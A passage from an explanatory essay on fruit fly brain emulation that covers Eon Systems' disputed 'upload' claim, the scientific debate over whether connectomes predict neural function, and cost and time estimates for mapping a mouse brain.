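Shiu ended his May 2026 talk with possible routes to embodied emulations of mammals. In *Scientists Upload Complete Fruit Fly Brain to Digital Body*, Barrientos quotes him as saying that the fly work "really suggests that getting a mouse connectome will be incredibly valuable". Barrientos does not say when or where Shiu made the remark, and wrongly attributes the fly's walking to its wiring alone.

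The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain, with its 70 million neurons, within two years. Wright called this ambitious in *Could This AI Simulated Brain Lead to Human Mind Uploading*, noting that researchers had taken nine years to map part of a mouse brain.

The largest piece of mouse brain that researchers have densely reconstructed is one cubic millimeter of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain, although Untapped Ventures wrote in its announcement as if the whole brain were already mapped. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that imaging the whole brain at a resolution of 10 nanometers would produce about one exabyte (a billion gigabytes) of data and take 20 of the fastest electron microscopes about four years of continuous scanning. Elsewhere in the same report, they suggest 40 to 50 microscopes for a five-year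 project, which shows how uncertain the estimate is.

Expansion microscopy could be faster. One method, LICONN, has imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimeter of mouse cortex in 6.5 hours, with enough detail to trace the neurons. At that rate, a single microscope would need roughly 370 years to image a whole mouse brain. Another type of microscope is about 56 times as fast, but its resolution is too coarse. If engineers could combine that speed with LICONN's detail, seven microscopes might finish in a year, so a two-year schedule for the imaging alone is not absurd.

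The next step would be to turn the images into a connectome. FlyWire's contributors spent about 19 minutes correcting each neuron. At that rate, a mouse's 70 million neurons would take 22 million hours, or around 11,000 person-years of full-time work, and mouse neurons are larger and more complex than a fly's. Untapped Ventures expects AI to cut the cost of this step by a factor of 1,000. If AI cut the labor by the same factor, the step would take about 11 person-years.

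| Estimate | What it covers | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eon's goal, as reported by The Decoder | Mouse emulation | Not stated | Two years |
| E11 Bio, a nonprofit developing brain-mapping tools | Mouse connectome only | $100 million | Five years |
| Zanichelli and colleagues | A comprehensive mouse program | $100 million to the billion-dollar range | About four years for imaging alone, with 20 electron microscopes |
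| Max Schons, who led the 2025 report | First convincing mouse emulation | About $1 billion | 2030s |

E11 Bio's figure, from Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains*, is a target that depends on tools still in development, and it is a hundredth of an earlier estimate by the Wellcome Trust. Schons, quoted in the forum essay, assumes that researchers will first succeed with a brain of under a million neurons. He allows for ten times the cost and ten more years. Neither he nor the 2025 report is independent of Shiu, who was a co-author, but that makes the gap between their figures and Eon's more significant. Eon's reported seed round would cover 3.5% of the lowest estimate, and TBPN reports that in March 2026 the company was raising money for the mouse work.

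Running the finished model would be comparatively easy. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a mouse brain model with simple neurons like those in Shiu's fly model would need one to two terabytes of memory, which a handful of current AI chips can provide.

The harder problem is finding out how the neurons behave. Light scatters in brain tissue, so microscopes can follow individual cells only in the outer 1 to 1.5 millimeters of a living mouse's brain. The largest recordings cover about a million neurons, just over 1% of the total, and are too slow to capture single spikes. Shiu and his co-authors therefore expect a mouse emulation to rely on predicting each neuron's activity from its structure and molecules, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

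They recommend learning how to do this in worms, young zebrafish and flies, where researchers can collect far more complete data. Validated emulations of those animals could then be used to justify the large investment a mammal would require. They also list, among the remaining projects, a model of the fly brain in which all neurons are active at their natural resting levels instead of silent, as they are in Shiu's model.

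## What the fly work shows: the points in dispute

Whether the fly results justify moving on to a mouse depends on two disputes. Neuroscientists have long disagreed about how much of a brain's function its wiring reveals, and Shiu's model gave them new evidence. The second dispute began in March 2026, when Eon announced that it had uploaded a fly.

### The case for wiring

At a Columbia University event in 2012, Sebastian Seung argued that a map of every connection in a brain could explain processes such as perception and memory. His opponent, J. Anthony Movshon of New York University, replied that someone could know every connection and still not understand how the brain turns electrical signals into thought and behavior. Researchers now have such a map for the fly, but The Transmitter reports that the debate continues.

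Shiu's model is some of the best evidence for Seung's side. Most of the neurons it predicted could move the proboscis did so in living flies, and it also reproduced a grooming circuit that was not used to tune it. If electrical synapses, cell shape or neuropeptides usually determined which neurons take part in these behaviors, a model that leaves them out should have failed far more often.

Seung also makes a practical argument, which holds even if the models are crude. A connectome lets researchers skip experiments on neurons that have no plausible route to the behavior they are studying, and he expects simulation to narrow the search further. In the halting study, for example, the simulation pointed to two of more than 1,000 descending neurons, and one of them turned out to help control walking speed.

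A second success came from modeling the visual system. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen and colleagues built a network from the wiring of the motion pathway and trained 50 versions of it to process simple movies. The activity of the simulated neurons agreed almost entirely with recordings from 26 earlier studies. The training filled in values that the connectome lacks, so the study did not test wiring alone. Lappalainen and colleagues also acknowledge that connectivity and function need not be closely linked, since very different networks can perform the same task. The results therefore support the claim that wiring predicts activity well when modelers also know what the circuit is for, which is weaker than the claim Seung's critics attack.

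A commentary in *Nature Methods*, *Linking structure and function* (2025), argues that fly maps already show that researchers can predict function from structure. John Tuthill of the University of Washington, who used a similar simulation to identify a circuit that seems to control walking, is more guarded. He told The Transmitter that most published models had predicted simple functions that researchers already understood from recordings. The review *Connectomes* likewise finds that, outside vision, wiring maps have more often confirmed and completed existing ideas about sensory circuits than produced unexpected ones. Much of Shiu's taste work fits that description, although the prediction about the Ir94e neurons was surprising.

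### Where wiring predicts poorly

In *Infrequent strong connections constrain connectomic predictions of neuronal function*, Currier and Clandinin (2025) of Stanford set out to find where such predictions fail in the fly's visual system. They bred flies in which a random 0.1% to 1% of neurons made a calcium indicator, so that they could identify each glowing cell by its shape. They showed the flies random patterns of blue and ultraviolet light, recorded from 571 regions in roughly 500 neurons, and worked out from each recording which features of the pattern had made the neuron respond. They could then compare the responses of 43 cell types with predictions from the connectome.

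Wiring predicted some properties well, including whether a neuron prefers edges at a particular angle. It poorly predicted the size of a neuron's receptive field, the part of the scene to which the neuron responds. Li (2025), in a summary of the study, gives a correlation of 0.19 between the size of a neuron's branches and the size of its receptive field, so branch size would explain less than 4% of the variation. Modelers often assume that a neuron with wide branches has a wide receptive field.

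Two other results are directly relevant to how Shiu's model combines a neuron's inputs. Currier (2025), in *Testing the power and limitations of predictive connectomics*, reports that the sum of a neuron's inputs, weighted by connection strength, describes its response poorly. Shiu's simulated neurons compute this sum before applying a threshold. In real flies, the strongest inputs had more influence than their share of the synapses would suggest. According to Li, only a tenth of all connections supplied at least 5% of a neuron's input, and a model in which these connections dominated did better than the weighted sum for 28 of the 43 cell types. Shiu's model also gives stronger connections more influence, but only in proportion to their number of synapses, so 100 synapses always have twice the effect of 50.

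The strength of a neuron's response also correlated with how densely input synapses covered it (0.55), but not significantly with their total number. Shiu's model uses the number of synapses, regardless of the cell's size.

Currier stressed to The Transmitter his finding that "similar connectivity does not allow you to predict similarities in function". But his conference abstract reports that neurons with similar responses do tend to have similar connections. Both can be true if many pairs of neurons have similar wiring and only some of those pairs also respond alike.

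This objection is stronger against guessing a neuron's role from its resemblance to a better-known neuron than against simulation. Shiu's simulation, for instance, correctly distinguished the JO-CE and JO-F neurons, whose connections to the grooming circuit look alike, because it also followed the signal through inhibitory cells.

### What a connectome omits

Eve Marder, who studies small neural circuits, objects to what the map leaves out. In a 2013 commentary, she and Cori Bargmann asked what researchers would need besides synaptic connections to build informative models. Marder's main example is electrical synapses, or gap junctions, which Shiu's model omits. Two neurons can have both an electrical and a chemical connection, so a map of chemical synapses may miss parallel routes. A simulation could then give the right answer for the wrong reason, or wrongly predict that silencing a neuron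 will block a signal.

Adriane Otopalik, a group leader at the Janelia Research Campus who trained with Marder, objects that a connectome captures a single moment and does not show how connections change with experience, which she considers "what makes a brain a brain". Feeding and antennal grooming are a lenient test in this respect, because flies do not have to learn either one. Mineault notes that fly brains are highly stereotyped and that learning shapes much more of the function of the mammalian cortex. If so, success with innate fly behavior is weak evidence that the same method would work in a mouse.

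Shiu and his colleagues conceded most of this in 2024, when they listed what their model omits and claimed only that it coarsely describes sensorimotor paths. Clandinin's view is similar. He thinks connectome simulations can give a "sketch" of what a brain area does, but that some modelers have read too much into individual neurons, like viewers inspecting single dots in a pointillist painting.

They differ over how much of the detail is reliable. Shiu's screen made a separate prediction for each of 106 cell types, which is close to checking the model's details, and most of its positive predictions held up. But it was an easier test than Currier and Clandinin's. It tested whether a neuron can move the proboscis, a yes-or-no result that a model can predict correctly while being wrong about how strongly the neuron fires, when it fires and what else it responds to. Feeding neurons are also only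 a few synapses from a motor neuron, so errors have little chance to build up. Neither study shows how well Shiu's model would do on a long circuit deep in the brain.

A fairer test would use such a circuit and fix the predictions in advance. Researchers could choose equal numbers of cell types that the model predicts will affect a behavior and types it predicts won't, so that always answering "no" would score only 50%. They could then activate and silence each type in living flies, and compare the model's accuracy with that of a simpler rule, such as counting the synapses along the shortest route. Repeating the simulation with input scaled to cell size, or with extra weight on strong connections, would show whether applying Currier and Clandinin's findings corrects the model's mistakes.

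Testing Marder's objection would require a map of the electrical synapses, and The Transmitter reports that scientists at Janelia are developing markers for them. If adding those synapses to the model changed few predictions, her objection would matter little for that circuit. To test Otopalik's objection, the same team could train one group of flies but not another, and check whether the same neurons drive the behavior in both groups.

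### "We've uploaded a fruit fly"

The dispute over whether the fly had been uploaded started with Eon's founders. Alexander Wissner-Gross posted the first video and called it the "world's first embodiment of a whole-brain emulation that produces multiple behaviors", according to The Verge's *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026). *The First whole-brain emulation* (Clark, 2026) reposts a passage in which Wissner-Gross wrote that viewers were watching "a copy of a biological brain" move a body, and that the question for the mouse had become "one of scale, not of kind".

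Michael Andregg was blunter in his announcement on 8 March, writing "We've uploaded a fruit fly" and saying that Eon considered the result "a real uploaded animal". Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026) quotes him as adding that nobody knows what the fly experiences, but that Eon takes seriously the possibility that it experiences something. He later told The Verge that the research group and its academic collaborators think the fly "is conscious in a limited sense".

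Andregg was speaking for a group that includes Shiu, but Shiu's own published wording is more restrained. Shiu's talk two months later was titled *Towards embodied, whole brain emulations*, which presents emulation as a goal. Eon Systems' technical post of 10 March is unsigned, but it names Shiu as one of five people who did the work. It describes the virtual fly as a work in progress and "a research platform and a demonstration platform", and does not call it an upload.

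The scientists The Verge consulted thought the post was better than the announcements but still inadequate. Shahab Bakhtiari of the University of Montreal wanted the code and enough technical detail for others to reproduce the result. Alexander Bates, who studies fly brains at Harvard Medical School, said Eon should compare the virtual fly's behavior with real data on defined measures. A hobbyist who rebuilt part of the system in about three days also complained, in *You wouldn't SIMULATE a fruit fly?*, that Eon had not released its code.

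Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University told The Verge that Eon was "not even close" to capturing the whole brain, because its model lacked neurotransmitters and the strengths of connections. This criticism is partly unfair to Shiu's model, which includes estimates of both. But nobody measured either directly for each connection, and the model does not reproduce the varied ways real synapses behave over time.

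### Could a script do the same?

The most damaging criticism concerns the body: Eon's controllers already produce walking and grooming, so the brain model only has to select among a few actions. Three rules might produce much the same video: eat when touching food, groom when dusty, and otherwise walk toward the taste. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that such a demonstration cannot distinguish an emulation from "a simple heuristic script", and that the body's controllers can hide the brain model's errors. The foundation had hosted Shiu at its 2025 workshop on testing brain emulations.

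Lifelike movement in a virtual fly reveals little about its brain model. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes a fly that walks and flies without a connectome, controlled by an artificial network trained to copy real flies. Carboncopies also points out that the lit-up neurons shown beside Eon's fly came from the separate visual model, not from Shiu's. A viewer could easily mistake them for the activity that made the fly walk and eat.

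Carboncopies goes too far, though, in suggesting that a random signal could pass for fly behavior. Random commands to good controllers would produce lifelike steps, but the fly would not reliably groom when dust collected or eat when it reached food. Something has to link each sensation to the right action, and in Eon's system that link runs through Shiu's model. In his 2024 experiments, shuffling the model's weights almost always stopped sugar from activating MN9, which gives some reason to think the wiring matters. The wiring may well be selecting the fly's actions, but the video cannot establish this because a script would select the same ones.

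Eon could test this by running the embodied fly with its real weights, with shuffled weights, and with the three-rule script in place of the brain. If the shuffled fly behaved as well as the original, the wiring would be irrelevant to the demonstration. If it failed, the wiring would matter, but the script might still do as well as the original, so the arena would need situations that the script has no rule for. Carboncopies notes that the virtual fly seems to face one task at a time, with a single correct response to each. Researchers could instead mix bitter compounds into the food, or add dust while the fly is eating, and see whether the model or the script better predicts what living flies do.

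Carboncopies would also look inside the model, since an emulation should reproduce a brain's internal activity as well as its results. One of its proposed checks uses the fly's internal compass, a ring of neurons around which activity moves as the animal turns. The same pattern should appear in the model when the virtual fly turns. A script could not pass this check because it has no neurons to compare.

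### Andregg's reply and the meaning of "upload"

When The Verge put the criticisms to Andregg, he stood by his claim but qualified it. He said Eon had never called the fly a perfect replica, and added, "I don't think of uploading as a binary concept". He thinks there are different levels of upload, and that nobody yet knows how much biology an upload must include to preserve the information that matters. He described the fly as a minimum viable product, a startup term for the simplest usable version of something.

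He has a point that emulation can come in degrees. The 2025 report that Shiu co-wrote defines emulation relative to a chosen level of detail, so a crude emulation can still be an emulation if it reproduces the causes of behavior at that level. It is harder to accept that uploading comes in degrees, because the word "upload" suggests that a particular animal is now in the computer. If any partial reproduction of a brain's wiring qualifies, then Shiu's 2024 model was already an upload, and so were many earlier models based on connectomes. Shiu and his colleagues did not call it one, and Eon did not make the brain model more faithful by adding a body.

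The philosophers The Verge interviewed also objected to the word "upload". Jonathan Birch of the London School of Economics said that nobody should speak of an "uploaded animal", because Eon aims to emulate only the brain. Tom McClelland of Cambridge thought that Eon had at best uploaded some of the fly's mind. The virtual fly is also a composite, with a brain map from one female, a body shape from another fly and controllers trained on the movements of others.

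A scale of fidelity would give Andregg's "levels" a definite meaning, and Eon says it is drafting one and will ask for comments. The decisive experiment for an upload in the ordinary sense would start with a living fly. Researchers would train it, for example to avoid an odor, then map its brain and check whether the simulation avoided the same odor while a simulation of an untrained fly did not. They would also need to identify the changes that learning makes at synapses from images of dead tissue. The FlyWire images cannot support this test because they contain no record of how the imaged fly behaved.

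### How the accuracy figures changed in the retelling

Two figures in the publicity seem to answer the demand for evidence: the 95% in Wissner-Gross's announcement, which Human Progress excerpts, and the "91% behavior accuracy" in Andregg's thread. Bates complained that Eon's post did not explain the 91%. Both figures match results from the 2024 tests, which were 91% for all the predictions together and 95% for the proboscis screen alone.

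Neither figure applies to the embodied fly, which did not exist when Shiu's team ran the tests, or covers walking, steering or the choice between eating and grooming. The meaning of the 95% figure then changed again in the press. Wright, citing Eon, wrote that an AI algorithm could match the firing of the virtual neurons to that of neurons in a real fly with 95% accuracy, but Shiu's team had not measured this.

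### The male fly map and the game demos

A new map may make the argument about the controllers easier to settle. On 3 September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced the complete connectome of a male fly's central nervous system, produced by Google with Janelia and other collaborators. The map contains more than 166,000 neurons, according to Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain*. It covers the brain, optic lobes and ventral nerve cord of a single animal, with the nerve fibers between brain and cord intact.

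Modelers can now follow a command from the brain into the circuits that coordinate the legs. If a simulated nerve cord produced a walking rhythm by itself, nobody could credit the walk to a controller trained on real flies. The modelers would still have to decide how strongly each motor neuron pulls on a joint, and the cord may depend on properties the map does not show.

The male map also allows a new test of Shiu's method. His team tuned and tested its model on one female's brain. Running the model on the male map with the same settings would show whether its predictions about feeding hold for another fly. Janelia reports 262 cell types that occur in only one sex and 114 that differ between the sexes, so some differences in the predictions would reflect real differences between the sexes. But if the predictions changed for neurons that have the same function in both sexes, the model would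 be fitting the peculiarities of one brain.

Within days of the map's release, people were connecting it to video games. *A Digital Fly Brain Has Taken Over the Internet* (Ferreira, 2026) lists demonstrations that included playing Doom, parallel parking and trading bitcoin. They raise the same difficulty as Eon's video, in a more extreme form. HotHardware's *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain* reports that the developer of the Doom project fed each frame of the game into sensory neurons and assigned the resulting activity to the game's controls. A fly has no natural response to Doom that could show whether those assignments were right.

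Mineault found that some projects had trained a flexible program on top of the connectome, which could learn the task regardless of the wiring. The creator of the Beat Saber demo said it had overlearned a single track and did not work on others. Shuffling the connections and retraining the system would be an easy check here too. If it still played just as well, the fly's wiring had contributed nothing specific to its success.
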